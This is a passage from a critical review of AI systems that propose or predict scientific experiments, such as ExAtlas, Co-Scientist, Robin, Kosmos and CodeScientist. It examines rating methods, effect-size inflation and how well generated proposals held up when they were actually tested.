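At the normal limit, the management and psychology archive produced no predictions in the wrong direction. Loosening the limit by half produced at least 13. The error rate depends on how many extra targets the looser limit let in, but the increase suggests that the limit helps exclude wrong predictions.

The high score in education has a more ordinary explanation. That archive contains only statistically significant findings (those too large for chance alone to explain easily), and most significant findings about educational programmes are positive. The What Works Clearinghouse, a US database that rates evaluations of such programmes, gives a rough idea of the proportion. HuffPost's *“Substantively Important” Isn’t Substantive. It Also Isn’t Important* reports a count of the database's reading and mathematics outcomes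 by Amanda Inns, a graduate student. Excluding the outcomes that were not significant leaves 184 positive and 10 negative ones. Someone who always answered "positive" without reading the descriptions would be right for 95% of them.

ExAtlas's education archive may have a different mix, but its comparison methods support the same conclusion. A language model given no past studies predicted the direction correctly 91% of the time. The plain average of the nine nearest experiments was correct 96.1% of the time, which differs from ExAtlas's result by about one target in the whole set. The education test therefore gives no sign that composition predicts direction better than a simple average.

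Filtering by significance also changes the question. Someone considering a new programme wants to know whether it will help, hurt or make no clear difference, but the education test covers only the direction of effects that were significant. An early draft of work by the economist Eva Vivalt on aid programmes in poorer countries, quoted in the forum post *How Much Can We Generalize from Impact Evaluations?*, reports that for the average combination of programme and outcome, 37% of studies found a significant benefit, 5% a significant harm, and 58% nothing significant. Dropping the 58% leaves a set in which 88% of results are positive, which makes direction easy to predict.

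Predictions can be much less accurate when null and unclear results are not filtered out. *How Much Can We Generalize From Impact Evaluations?* (Vivalt, 2020) found that effects differ widely between studies and that programmes run by governments had smaller effects than those run by academics or charities. According to Collins's summary in *Generalisability*, Vivalt's review of 635 papers found that one study's effect correctly predicted the direction of a similar study's effect 61% of the time. This figure doesn't predict how accurate ExAtlas would be on scenario experiments or school curricula, because Vivalt studied development programmes and based each prediction on one earlier study rather than a weighted group.

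The rank correlation of 0.709 is better evidence for composition in education than the 95.9%. Always answering "positive" does not rank the programmes, so a method needs some information about which programmes work better than others to reach 0.709. ExAtlas also had a higher correlation and smaller errors than every comparison method in both archives. If those advantages remain when whole studies are removed, they would support the modest claim that past experiments, suitably weighted, give some information about the relative size of effects in similar ones.

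### Explaining conflicts

The second test used the cases in which ExAtlas accepted a target but predicted the wrong direction. The first test counts these cases as errors, while the second treats them as conflicts in the literature and starting points for theory. Either reading could be right for a given case, and a researcher can't tell which from the mismatch alone. The 95.9% score in education implies about 22 wrong directions, but only 12 conflicts reached the experts, probably because o3 screened the cases first and only those it labeled as real contradictions between the target's result and the earlier ones went further.

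Four doctoral students in social science judged the 13 conflicts in management and psychology and the 12 in education. For each case, they wrote down how the findings might fit together before reading o3's explanation and comparing it with their own. In management and psychology, o3 and the students had the same broad explanation in an average of 8 of the 13 cases, or 61.5%. In education, they had the same broad explanation in an average of 9.7 of the 12 cases, or 80.6%. The students' judgments matched one another 88.1% of the time.

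Asking the experts to commit themselves first was a good choice, because a fluent explanation is hard to ignore after reading it. "The same broad direction" is a loose standard, though, since two people can agree that context matters while disagreeing about which context. One disagreement concerned an experiment in which a participant's gender affected how competent they felt when a coworker gave them a kind of help that did not empower them. The effect was the reverse of that for empowering help. o3 proposed a theory of threats and benefits. One expert answered that it was the "same mechanism, opposite types of interaction" and added "nothing new". The experimenters had built the reversal into the design, so finding it again explained little. Four other cases were similar.

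The prompt gave o3 little reason to offer chance as an explanation. It asks for concrete reasons for the conflict and lists differences in context, populations, measurement and theory, but not chance. Yet one of the conflicting results may be wrong, which is a serious possibility in fields where about half of retested findings replicate. A model asked for a single theory that accommodates all the results will produce one whether or not there is anything to explain. The experts also had to reconcile the findings, so their agreement with o3 doesn't rule out chance.

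The October version corrects the mislabelled result in this prompt, which now gives o3 the observed effect instead of the calculated one. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge the test's limits, writing that "ratification is not validation". They recommend running experiments that would distinguish o3's theories from others, but have not yet reported any.

### Rating bridge experiments

Zhang and colleagues tested the bridge experiments only through ratings. They prepared two kinds of list for targets that ExAtlas had rejected. One kind contained bridge experiments written by DeepSeek-R1. The other contained the published experiments that ExAtlas used as sources when it was forced to compose the target anyway. They collected 100 lists of each kind for each archive.

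Three doctoral students and three undergraduates with backgrounds in organisational psychology or related fields scored the experiments from 1 to 5 on feasibility, plausibility and connectedness. Feasibility meant how easily someone could carry out the experiment. Plausibility meant how likely the treatment and outcome were to be meaningfully related. Connectedness meant how well the experiment helped to link or explain the studies it was supposed to join.

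| Archive | Quality | Published experiments | Bridge experiments | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Management and psychology | Feasibility | 4.89 | 4.88 | 0.642 |
| Management and psychology | Plausibility | 3.78 | 3.96 | 0.040 |
| Management and psychology | Connectedness | 4.10 | 4.29 | 0.031 |
| Education | Feasibility | 4.50 | 4.61 | 0.047 |
| Education | Plausibility | 3.79 | 4.04 | 0.001 |
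| Education | Connectedness | 3.61 | 4.14 | below 0.001 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two kinds of experiment deserved the same scores. At the usual threshold of 0.05, the bridge experiments scored significantly higher on everything except feasibility in management and psychology, where nearly nine in ten scores were already at the maximum.

But three raters scored only published experiments, and the other three scored only bridge experiments. Some people give higher scores than others. If one of three raters scores everything half a point higher than the others, the group's average rises by about 0.17, which is almost the whole difference in plausibility between published and bridge experiments in management and psychology. Random assignment can't even out such differences among only six people, and high agreement within one group doesn't show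 whether the other group would have agreed with them. Having every rater score a mixture of both kinds would have avoided the problem without requiring more ratings.

The p-values are also too small. They match a calculation that treats the 200 scores for each kind of experiment as independent, but those scores are pairs of ratings of 100 experiments. Two people rating the same experiment tend to give similar scores, so the second rating adds less information than a rating of a new experiment would. Adjusting for this with the published agreement statistics widens the margins of error by roughly 30%. The two significant differences in management and psychology then have p-values of about 0.1. In education, the differences in plausibility and connectedness remain significant, connectedness by a wide margin.

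The comparison on connectedness was also easy for the bridge experiments to win. ExAtlas had already rejected these targets because the published experiments did not reach them, and DeepSeek-R1 had written the bridge experiments specifically to make the connection, so it would have been surprising if the raters had preferred the published ones. A more demanding test would compare DeepSeek-R1's proposals with those of a researcher who knew the field, or with proposals from the same model without ExAtlas's map. Either comparison would show whether the map improves the proposals.

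In both archives, raters found the relationships in the bridge experiments more plausible than those in the published experiments, even though the published experiments had all been run, with measured effects reported, and none of the bridge experiments had. Zhang and colleagues conclude from this comparison that the proposals "remain empirically grounded". A better conclusion is that plausibility ratings don't measure truth. If they did, relationships that somebody had observed should have scored at least as well as relationships that a model had made up.

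There are good reasons to expect invented experiments to seem more plausible than real ones. The top score on the scale was for a relationship that is very likely and well supported by existing knowledge, so a surprising result scores lower even if it is correct. Journals tend to publish surprising results, whereas language models tend to write what is typical, and DeepSeek-R1's prompt included an instruction to avoid contradicting the existing evidence. In education, the plausibility scores of the bridge experiments clustered around "very plausible", with a standard deviation of 0.49. The scores of the published experiments had a standard deviation of 0.98, and raters found some of those findings hard to believe.

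A high plausibility score may count against running an experiment. If everyone can guess the result, the experiment will teach researchers little unless they need the exact size of the effect. The size might matter for a bridge, since composition requires an effect to average. The raters did not judge that, and they had no scale for whether someone had already done the experiment.

Nobody has run any of the bridge experiments, so nobody knows how often the stated relationships are true. Researchers could get a first estimate without recruiting participants by hiding published experiments that connect a target to the rest of an archive and asking the model to fill the gap. They would then check whether it proposes similar experiments and correctly guesses the direction of their results. The hidden papers would have to be newer than the model, because it might have been trained on older ones.

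In their ethics statement, Zhang and colleagues ask for more caution than the rating results might suggest. They want the outputs treated as candidate research directions and reviewed by experts before anyone uses them in practice, and they ask researchers to disclose any use of generated ideas. They also warn that a proposal may reflect biases in the model's training data or resemble existing work without crediting it, as o3's theory about age and hiring resembled that of Lee and colleagues.

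## What happens when experiments proposed by other systems are carried out?

Nobody has run any of ExAtlas's bridge experiments, but researchers have carried out proposals from several other systems. Those proposals looked much less promising once there were results. Most of the evidence comes from computer science and biomedicine, so it is only a rough guide to how bridge experiments would fare in psychology or education.

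### How other systems arrive at an experiment

ExAtlas starts from a gap in its map, whereas most other systems start from a few papers and ask a language model for something new. In *SciMON* (2023), an early example, the model reads the background to a problem and related ideas from the literature, then writes a new idea. The system compares this idea with existing papers and, if it finds a close match, prompts the model to make the idea more novel. Because novelty here means distance from earlier texts, a nonsensical idea could also count as novel. SciMON's developers found that its ideas still fell far behind those in published papers in novelty, depth and usefulness.

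*ResearchAgent* (2024) starts with one core paper, then adds papers linked to it and concepts that recur across many others. Its language model writes the problem, method and experiment in separate stages, according to *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (2026), which compares several such systems. Other language models then review the proposal, and the first model revises it in response. Shahhosseini, Marioriyad and colleagues (2025) warn in *Large Language Models for Scientific Idea Generation*, a survey of these methods, that relying heavily on retrieved papers can pull ideas towards topics that are already well studied.

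*CodeScientist* (Jansen, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of the same name that uses a form of genetic search, which, like evolution, produces new candidates by combining two parents or changing one. Each prompt contains two randomly chosen papers and summaries of short pieces of working code, such as code for calling a language model or drawing a plot. The model has to combine the papers' ideas, extend them, challenge an assumption or fill a gap. The code summaries keep the proposals realistic. Nearly all the ideas from an early version were too complex or too open-ended for the system to build, so the developers steered it towards experiments that it could probably run. CodeScientist writes the program for each experiment, runs it and tries to fix any errors.

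*Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025) describes Google's Co-Scientist system. A scientist states a goal in ordinary language, and several copies of Google's Gemini model work on it with different instructions. Some generate hypotheses, others criticise them or check them against the literature, and others combine or rewrite the best ones. The system ranks the hypotheses in a tournament, comparing two at a time in a simulated debate. The model picks the winner, which gains points under Elo, the rating system used in chess.

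Across 203 research goals, the Elo ratings of Co-Scientist's hypotheses rose the longer it worked. But Gemini both generates the hypotheses and judges the debates that determine their ratings, so the rise only means that later hypotheses win more of those debates. Gottweis and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings are not based on an independent ground truth. They also asked experts to rank the output of four systems on 11 of the goals. Co-Scientist had the best average rank, 2.36, but random ranking would have given every system an average of 2.5.

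### Research ideas before and after the work

The most direct evidence on ratings comes from two Stanford University studies. The first, *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024), compared researchers' ideas with a language model's. All the ideas were about prompting, or finding better ways to instruct a language model. Forty-nine researchers were each paid $300 to write one idea. On the same topics, Claude 3.5 Sonnet read related papers and wrote 4,000 ideas per topic, of which only about 200 were distinct. It then ranked them by comparing them in pairs. A researcher, rather than the model, picked the best of the model's ideas to form a separate group of 49.

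Si and colleagues used a language model to rewrite all the human and model ideas in one style, so that reviewers could not tell the source from the writing. Seventy-nine researchers then wrote 298 reviews. Each reviewer scored ideas from both sources, unlike the raters of ExAtlas's bridge experiments.

On a scale from 1 to 10, the model's ideas averaged 5.64 for novelty and the human ideas 4.84, a statistically significant difference. The overall scores were much closer, at 4.85 for the model and 4.68 for the humans, and the model's ideas scored slightly lower on feasibility. The human ideas were probably not the writers' best, since 37 of the 49 writers came up with theirs on the spot, and on average the writers placed their idea at about the top 43% of their own past ideas.

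For the second study, *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 researchers to carry out the ideas. They randomly assigned each researcher one idea from the topics that person preferred. Twenty-four of the ideas came from the model and 19 from people. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours each and wrote a short paper about the results. They could change details such as the dataset, but not the proposed method. Another 58 researchers then wrote 181 reviews of the papers and code without knowing where the ideas came from.

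| Score (1 to 10) | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | Model ideas, before | Model ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Scores for the model's ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on all four measures. The model's ideas also ended up with lower scores on all four, but those final differences are not significant when each idea counts once. Some become significant if each of the 181 reviews counts separately, but that treats several reviews of one project as independent evidence. The study therefore shows that the model's advantage disappeared, but does not establish whether the human ideas were better.

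Effectiveness is the most informative measure because reviewers predicted how well a method would do against existing ones before the experiment, then rated it on the observed results. On the later review form, a 6 means noticeable improvements on some tests, a 5 means mixed results, and a 3 means mostly no improvement over existing methods. The model's ideas were predicted to score 6 but scored about 4.

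The reviewers' comments help explain the fall. Reviewers of bare ideas often assumed that the method would work, and one wrote that a proposal would make a solid paper if the experiments succeeded. Reviewers of finished projects could see the results, and they also noticed missing comparisons and high computing costs, which hardly any reviewers of the bare ideas had raised. Some of the model's plans were also impractical. One called for a dataset that does not exist. Six proposed human evaluation, which the researchers replaced with automatic scoring to save time and money. In at least one case, the promised study with native speakers had been a major reason for the high excitement scores. But leaving out all six ideas did not change the findings.

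Luck may account for part of the drop. The 24 model ideas in the second study had an average predicted effectiveness of 6.00, while the model's ideas in the first study averaged about 5.5. Ideas that receive generous ratings by chance tend to score lower the next time, whether or not anyone carries them out. This could explain perhaps half a point of the 1.88-point fall in effectiveness, but not the rest.

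Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from 2024 and is much weaker than current models, so the gap may now be smaller. Prompting methods are also unusually easy to test and vary. But the reviewers would face the same difficulty whichever model wrote the proposal, because anyone who reads a plan without results has to guess how it will turn out.

### From fifty ideas to six results

CodeScientist runs its own experiments, so its developers could test many more ideas. Jansen and colleagues gave it 57 papers about software agents and the virtual environments in which researchers test them, and it generated about 2,000 ideas. A human expert chose 50 that looked workable and different from one another, and added brief comments. CodeScientist tried each idea five times. On average, an attempt cost $4.23 and took a little over two hours. Only 41% of the 250 attempts ran to completion.

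The system flagged results from 19 of the 50 ideas as interesting. Three outside researchers read the papers it had written about them, and a majority judged 13 to be both reasonably sound and at least slightly new. One of the developers then read the code and repeated the experiments with more data, and six results held up.

Three of the seven results rejected at this last step were effects that disappeared in the larger sample, although all three outside reviewers had accepted each one as sound and new. Other results relied on comparisons that were too easy, such as testing a specially built agent against one that acted at random. In one case, the program did not do what the paper described.

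Unanimous approval was a poor guide to which results would survive. The outside reviewers all accepted eight of the 13 results as sound and novel, but only four of those survived. Of the five on which the reviewers disagreed, two survived. The sample is too small to show that agreement among reviewers is useless. But these reviewers could read about a completed experiment, which is more than anyone rating a proposal can do, and they were still wrong about half of the results they all accepted.

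The surviving results are modest, as Jansen and colleagues acknowledge. One is that a language model's confidence in its predictions about a virtual world has little to do with whether they are correct, which earlier work had shown for other tasks. Human selection seems to have helped a good deal. In a pilot without human input, two results from 100 ideas passed the developers' own review, compared with six from the 50 ideas that the expert had chosen.

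### Drugs tested on cells

Biomedical researchers can test a proposed drug fairly quickly on cells in a dish. Gottweis and colleagues did this for acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive blood cancer. They had Co-Scientist search a list of 2,300 approved drugs for new uses and showed oncologists its 30 top-ranked candidates for leukaemia. The oncologists chose five drugs to test. Three inhibited the leukaemia cells, while pravastatin and dimethyl fumarate had little or no effect.

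In the next, harder test, Co-Scientist had to propose drugs with no earlier laboratory evidence against this leukaemia. Experts again chose which to test, this time three, and only one, KIRA6, clearly worked. The researchers measured the concentration needed to halve the cells' growth, so a lower number means a stronger effect. It was 10 nanomolar in one type of leukaemia cell, KG-1a, and 180 in the non-leukaemia control cells. Gottweis and colleagues suggest that this 18-fold difference could make treatment possible.

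The results were less encouraging for the other three types of leukaemia cell, which needed 144, 870 and 1,750 nanomolar of KIRA6, so in two of the four types the drug harmed the control cells at lower doses than it harmed the cancer cells. The two failed drugs showed little effect in the type that needed 1,750 nanomolar, and they might have done better in another.

| Co-Scientist's proposals | Tested | Outcome |
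|---|---|---|
| Single leukaemia drugs, first selection | 5 | 3 inhibited leukaemia cells |
| Single leukaemia drugs with no earlier evidence | 3 | 1 inhibited leukaemia cells |
| Combinations of leukaemia drugs | 7 | 2 had a stronger joint effect than expected in both cell types tested |
| Targets for treating liver scarring | 3 | 2 led to drugs that reduced scarring in lab-grown liver tissue |

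The combinations' effects depended heavily on the type of cell. Five of the seven had a stronger joint effect than expected in one type of leukaemia cell and three did in the other, but only two did in both.

Experts used their knowledge of the disease to choose every candidate from a longer list, so these success rates are less remarkable than they would be for drugs drawn at random. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) draws the suitably narrow conclusion that the system generated candidates that received laboratory support in settings guided by experts. This support falls well short of showing that the drugs work in patients. Binimetinib, one of the three successes in the first test, inhibited most of the leukaemia cells at concentrations as low as 2 nanomolar, but it had already shown limited benefit in a trial with patients whose leukaemia had returned or resisted treatment.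 Co-Scientist suggested giving it earlier in the disease instead, and tests in a dish cannot show whether that would help.

Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (2025) report a similar test of Robin, a system built at FutureHouse, a research organisation in San Francisco. They gave Robin the name of a disease, dry age-related macular degeneration, a major cause of blindness. Robin searched the literature and proposed helping certain cells in the retina clear away debris. It then suggested 30 drugs that might do this, and a language model ranked them by comparing them in pairs. The researchers tested the top five by measuring how many fluorescent beads cultured cells swallowed. Robin used the results to propose more drugs, and the researchers tested ten of those.

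The best drug was ripasudil, which is approved in Japan for glaucoma. According to Robin's data analysis software, treated cells took up 7.5 times as many beads as untreated ones. A human scientist who analysed the same data found that they took up 1.75 times as many. The human analysis included an extra step to remove background signal, but there was very little to remove, so that probably doesn't explain the difference. Both analyses found an improvement, but anyone who used the larger figure to plan the next study would expect far too large an effect.

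Robin's success rate is hard to work out because Ghareeb and colleagues describe the two most successful drugs in the text but don't count the failures. Their list of drug doses also contains 15 compounds beyond those in the first round, although the text describes tests of only ten.

### Answers that were already there

A successful test is less impressive if the system had already read about the result. Robin's first success was a compound called Y-27632. When Ghareeb and colleagues looked into why Robin had proposed it, they found that one paper in its literature search had already shown the same effect in retinal cells from human donors. Robin's second success, ripasudil, blocks the same enzyme as Y-27632, so it followed fairly directly from the first.

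Robin connected this known effect with dry macular degeneration, much as Swanson connected fish oil with Raynaud's disease. Ghareeb and colleagues believe that nobody had proposed these drugs for that purpose before. But the experiment tested whether such drugs make the cells swallow more, which was already partly known. The new idea, that this would protect people's sight, remains untested.

Co-Scientist's best-known success raises a different problem. Researchers had discovered how certain pieces of DNA, some carrying genes for antibiotic resistance, spread among many species of bacteria, but had not yet published the finding. They gave Co-Scientist some background and asked for an explanation. Within two days, its top-ranked hypothesis matched their finding that the DNA uses the tails of different viruses to get into different bacteria.

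Co-Scientist can't have copied an unpublished paper. But the researchers already knew that the question had an interesting answer, and choosing the right question is a large part of most discoveries. Earlier papers may also have contained many of the steps. The experiment came before the hypothesis here, so the match is a good sign that the system can reason its way to a correct explanation, but it doesn't show how often the top-ranked hypothesis would be correct for a question nobody had answered.

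Kosmos, from Edison Scientific, avoids part of this problem by working with data. A scientist supplies a dataset and a goal, and the system spends up to 12 hours analysing the data and reading papers (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, *Kosmos*, 2025). Its reports rest on measurements that somebody made, though it does not run new laboratory experiments. Three of the seven discoveries highlighted in the paper reproduce findings that people had already made.

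One of the three findings came from a study of how cooling protects the brains of mice. Kosmos identified the same main change in metabolism as the original researchers, with almost identical effect sizes. This match is a good check on its analysis, but two competent analyses of the same data ought to agree. The original researchers had also decided which mice to cool and what to measure, so the dataset already reflected much of their thinking. Another of the three findings was already in print. Kosmos did not open that paper during its run, but its language model might have encountered the finding in training.

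Mitchener and colleagues also asked scientists to check 102 statements from three Kosmos reports without seeing the code or papers behind them. The scientists supported 79.4% of the statements. Judging by the percentages for each kind, they supported 47 of 55 statements about data analysis and 23 of 28 about the literature, but only 11 of 19 that interpreted the two together. These interpretive statements are the most similar to a bridge experiment, because they combine separate pieces of evidence into a claim that neither piece contains.

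Data may also improve the hypotheses themselves more than further reading does. In *Literature Meets Data*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had language models generate hypotheses from papers, data, or both, then tested the hypotheses on five datasets. Hypotheses generated from both outperformed those from papers alone by 15.75%, but those from data alone by only 3.37%.

### Judging a design without running it

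Because running experiments is expensive, other researchers have tried to measure the quality of a design directly. SCOPE, a benchmark published in August 2026, does this for machine learning. In *Can LLM design high-quality experiments?*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave language models the problem, related work and method from each of 300 leading conference papers, but withheld the experiments and had the models design their own. GPT-5.2 then compared each plan with the published one and scored each of six parts out of five, for a maximum of 30.

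The seven models averaged 14.81. Claude 4.5 Sonnet scored highest at 18.62, followed by GPT-5.2 at 18.22, though stronger models have appeared since. All seven were better at the outline than at the details. Claude 4.5 Sonnet scored 4.62 out of 5 for planning additional analyses but 2.01 for choosing datasets. No model reached 3 for its choice of datasets, comparison methods or measures. Web search made no significant difference for five of the seven models and lowered GPT-5.2's score to 16.77. A more structured procedure, with datasets and comparison methods chosen before the experiments were planned, raised GPT-5.2's score to 20.47.

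The weakness in details fits the experience of researchers who had to replace unsuitable datasets when they carried out Claude 3.5 Sonnet's ideas. But SCOPE measures how closely a plan resembles the one in the original paper, so a different plan could lose points even if it were just as good or better. Nobody ran any of the plans, so we can't tell from the scores whether a plan with 20 points would produce more reliable results than one with 12. GPT-5.2 also graded all the plans, including its own.

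Language models are even worse at rejecting bad designs. For *SoundnessBench*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) created 1,099 proposals by removing the results from papers submitted to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference. Based on the original reviewers' scores, they labeled 641 proposals as sound and 458 as weak. Twelve language models then judged the proposals and, on average, approved 91.8% of the sound ones but also 74.0% of the weak ones.

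Ho and colleagues told the models to reject a proposal unless it was clearly strong. Approval of weak proposals fell to 19.9%, but approval of sound ones also fell, to 36.2%. GPT-5.4 rejected every proposal in the set. For most models, the stricter instruction mainly changed how often they approved proposals and did little to help them tell good designs from bad ones. Claude Opus 4.6, however, became more accurate.

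The labels are flawed because the conference reviewers, unlike the models, had seen the results and may have judged a design weak only because it failed. To check this, Ho and colleagues had 12 machine-learning researchers judge 327 of the proposals without seeing the results. The models still approved 64.8% of those the researchers considered unsound. A system that uses a language model to filter its own proposals would therefore let most of the unsound ones through, unless its developers had tested the filter first.

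### How far a rating predicts the outcome

For the 43 ideas that researchers carried out, Si and colleagues calculated the correlation between the scores before the work and those after it.

| Score | Model ideas (24) | Human ideas (19) |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | −0.02 | −0.08 |
| Excitement | −0.32 | 0.21 |
| Effectiveness | 0.17 | 0.02 |
| Overall | −0.09 | 0.16 |

With only 24 ideas, none of these correlations is clearly different from zero. The overall correlation of −0.09 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.48 to 0.32. The −0.32 for excitement could easily be chance, so it doesn't show that exciting ideas do worse. The study rules out a strong relationship between early and late scores, but early ratings might still be slightly useful.

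One reason for the weak correlations is that reviewers hardly agree with one another about ideas without results, and a score that would be quite different with other reviewers can't predict much about the outcome. In their first study, Si and colleagues split the reviewers of each idea into two groups and checked whether both groups put the same ideas near the top and bottom. The groups agreed 56.1% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. For conference papers about language models, which include results, the figure was 71.9%.

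A language model can give more consistent ratings without giving more accurate ones. Ghareeb and colleagues showed Robin's judge the same pairs of drug candidates twice, and it made the same choice 88% of the time, compared with 61% for human experts. But the researchers had built the judge's instructions from experts' choices, and about seven of its top ten candidates were also in the experts' top ten. The judge is therefore likely to share the experts' mistakes and repeat them more consistently.

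The laboratory tests can't show whether ranking helped, because the researchers tested only candidates that the system and the experts had favoured. If three of five favoured drugs work, the ranking is valuable when only one in twenty of the other drugs would have worked, but not when three in five would have. Robin's first list had 25 candidates outside the top five. Testing some of the lowest-ranked ones in the same way would have provided this comparison at little extra cost.

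Ratings can help remove proposals that nobody could carry out, and an expert's choice of ideas seems to have improved CodeScientist's yield. But there is no good evidence that, among workable proposals, the higher-rated ones turn out better. The same is true of the plausibility scores for ExAtlas's bridge experiments. To have a good chance of detecting a modest correlation of 0.3 between early ratings and outcomes, researchers would need to carry out about 85 ideas, which would take almost 9,000 hours at 103 hours each.

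## Can a language model supply the result as well as the design?

Researchers have also tried to get results from language models without running the experiments. The models often predict the direction of an effect correctly, and some rank treatments by strength about as well as human experts do. They are much worse at predicting how large an effect is, or whether there is one. Data from people can correct these errors, but collecting that data means running at least part of the experiment.

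### Predicting survey experiments

The working paper *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, describes a test of GPT-4 on 70 preregistered survey experiments with representative samples of Americans. Hewitt and colleagues gave the model a description of an imaginary respondent, the message shown in one condition, and the survey question, then asked how that respondent would answer. The predicted effect was the difference between the average answers in two conditions. Across 476 effects, the predictions had a correlation of 0.85 with the actual effects, at least as good as the forecasts of human judges.

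Ashokkumar and colleagues published a revised version in *Nature* in 2026, *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*, which covers 469 effects and 119,330 participants. The correlation stayed high for studies that had not been published or posted by GPT-4's training cutoff, so the model can't simply have repeated results from its training data. This matters for bridge experiments, which have no published results.

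However, the predicted effects were too large. Steve Bickley, an economist at QUT in Australia who wrote a commentary on the study, puts them at around twice the real ones. Correlation cannot be used to detect this kind of error, because it would be a perfect 1 even if every prediction were double the true effect.

The difference matters when planning a study. Suppose a mindfulness break has a true effect of 0.2. An experimenter needs about 390 students in each group for an 80% chance of a significant result. If a model predicts 0.4, the same calculation gives only 98 per group, and with that many students the chance of detecting the true effect is about 29%. The experimenter could halve every prediction first, but researchers needed results from people to learn that two was the right number to divide by, and it may be wrong for other kinds of experiment.

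Survey experiments also suit a language model unusually well, because participants read a text and answer a question about it, and the model can read the same text. In a second archive, of 15 "megastudies" that each compared many treatments, Ashokkumar and colleagues found lower correlations, though about as high as those of pooled expert forecasts. Combining the model's forecasts with human ones worked better than either alone, which suggests that people and the model make partly different mistakes.

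The accuracy of the forecasts also depends heavily on the model. In *Can large language models help predict results*, Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024) asked two OpenAI models and 119 human experts to forecast the findings of a large experiment on emotions, gender and social perceptions. The correlation with the observed effects was 0.87 for the experts' pooled forecasts and 0.89 for GPT-4's. GPT-3.5's forecasts were practically worthless, with a correlation of 0.07. Researchers could tell which forecasts to ignore only by comparing them with the observed effects.

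### Predicting field experiments

A field experiment takes place in ordinary life, for example by giving housing vouchers to some families and checking who has a job afterward. In *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, Chen, Hu and Lu (2025) collected 276 field experiments from leading economics journals, with 1,261 conclusions in total. They had Claude 3 Opus write two false alternatives to each conclusion. If the paper found that vouchers reduce employment, the alternatives were that vouchers increase employment and that there is no relationship. A GPT model then read a description of the experiment and chose one of the three conclusions.

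GPT chose correctly 78% of the time on average, against 33% for guessing. It answered each question several times, and was right almost every time on 71% of the conclusions and wrong almost every time on 18%. Repeating a question therefore does little to reveal a bad prediction. If a researcher kept only the questions on which GPT was nearly always right or nearly always wrong, it would still be wrong on about a fifth of them, hardly better than the overall error rate of 22%.

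The failures were concentrated in experiments on ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas. An experiment's topic is therefore some indication that GPT's prediction may be wrong, but the procedure does not use it. GPT had to pick one of the three options every time, whereas ExAtlas can return no prediction.

The 78% figure covers only the direction of effects. Chen and colleagues removed effect sizes from 86 conclusions because earlier work suggested that models could not yet predict them. GPT may have seen many of the papers in training, since the collection goes back to 2000, so the researchers looked separately at experiments published in 2024.

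Preparing the test also produced some generated findings by accident. Claude 3 Opus had extracted the conclusions from the papers, and when the researchers checked them by hand, they threw out 377 (23%) that made no sense or did not appear in the paper. Without that check, these unusable conclusions would have been in the answer key as "observed results". Claude 3 Opus is an old model, and a current one would probably do better.

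### Trial reports with a chosen outcome

Chen and colleagues gave a model the setting of an experiment and asked for the outcome. In *Retrieval-Reasoning Large Language Model-based Synthetic Clinical Trial Generation*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2024) instead chose the outcome and had a model write the trial. They wanted more data to train software that predicts whether clinical trials will succeed. Real trials are expensive, and privacy rules restrict what hospitals can share. The US registry ClinicalTrials.gov held 494,290 trials, but a team at the company IQVIA had labeled only 26,768 of them as successes or failures.

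The method starts with a drug that has at least three successful and three failed trials in the registry. GPT-4o-mini receives three real reports on that drug, all from successful trials or all from failed ones, and writes five reasons for the outcome. The prompt includes the instruction to "be creative and write unique reasons". The model then receives the reasons and the same three reports, with an instruction to write a new report on the same drug with the same outcome. Xu and colleagues generated 3,358 reports this way.

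The outcome of such a trial is part of the model's input, so anyone who asks for 100 successful trials of a drug will get 100 reports of success, whatever the drug does to patients. These reports can't add anything to what the real trials showed about the drug, and the model's explanations for its success or failure are guesses based on three examples.

The synthetic reports may still be useful as training material. Xu and colleagues used them to train a classifier that sorts trial reports into likely successes and likely failures. It did better when trained on a mixture of real and synthetic reports than on either kind alone. This gain is useful if it holds up on real trials that the classifier has not seen. But the synthetic reports name real drugs and copy the registry's format, so a reader who found one outside the training set could easily mistake it for a report of a trial with real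 patients.

### Acting out an experiment

In *Automated Social Science*, Manning, Zhu and Horton (2024) had GPT-4 act out whole encounters, rather than simulating single answers to survey questions as Hewitt and colleagues did. A user types in a situation, such as two people bargaining over a mug, and GPT-4 picks an outcome to measure (whether they agree on a deal) and some possible causes (the buyer's budget, the seller's lowest acceptable price and the seller's attachment to the mug). The system sets up separate copies of GPT-4 as buyers and sellers, varies the causes from one pair to the next, and lets each pair talk for up to twenty turns. It then asks the copies what happened and fits a statistical model to their answers.

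In simulated negotiations over a mug, deals were more likely when the seller was less attached to it. In a simulated bail hearing, a remorseful defendant got lower bail, but the number of cases the judge had already heard made no difference. In a simulated job interview for a lawyer, only passing the bar exam mattered, not the candidate's height or the interviewer's friendliness. So the system doesn't just confirm whatever it tests, although none of the results is surprising.

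Manning and colleagues also described the same experiments to GPT-4 and asked it to predict the effects without simulating them. Its predictions mostly had the right sign but were on average 13.2 times as large as the effects in the simulations. They conclude that simulation draws out information from the model that direct questions don't. Their simulated auction supports this. Its prices came close to the second-highest amount that any bidder was willing to pay, as auction theory predicts, while the direct predictions were far off.

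The experiments on the mug, the bail hearing and the job interview had no such outside standard. GPT-4 produced both the predicted and the simulated effects, so the factor of 13.2 measures how far two uses of one model disagree, and the simulated effects could themselves be far from how people behave. Even a careful review of simulated participants, *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026), cites the comparison to support a point about predicting the sign of human effects, although no people took part in the experiments.

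### Effects that people did not show

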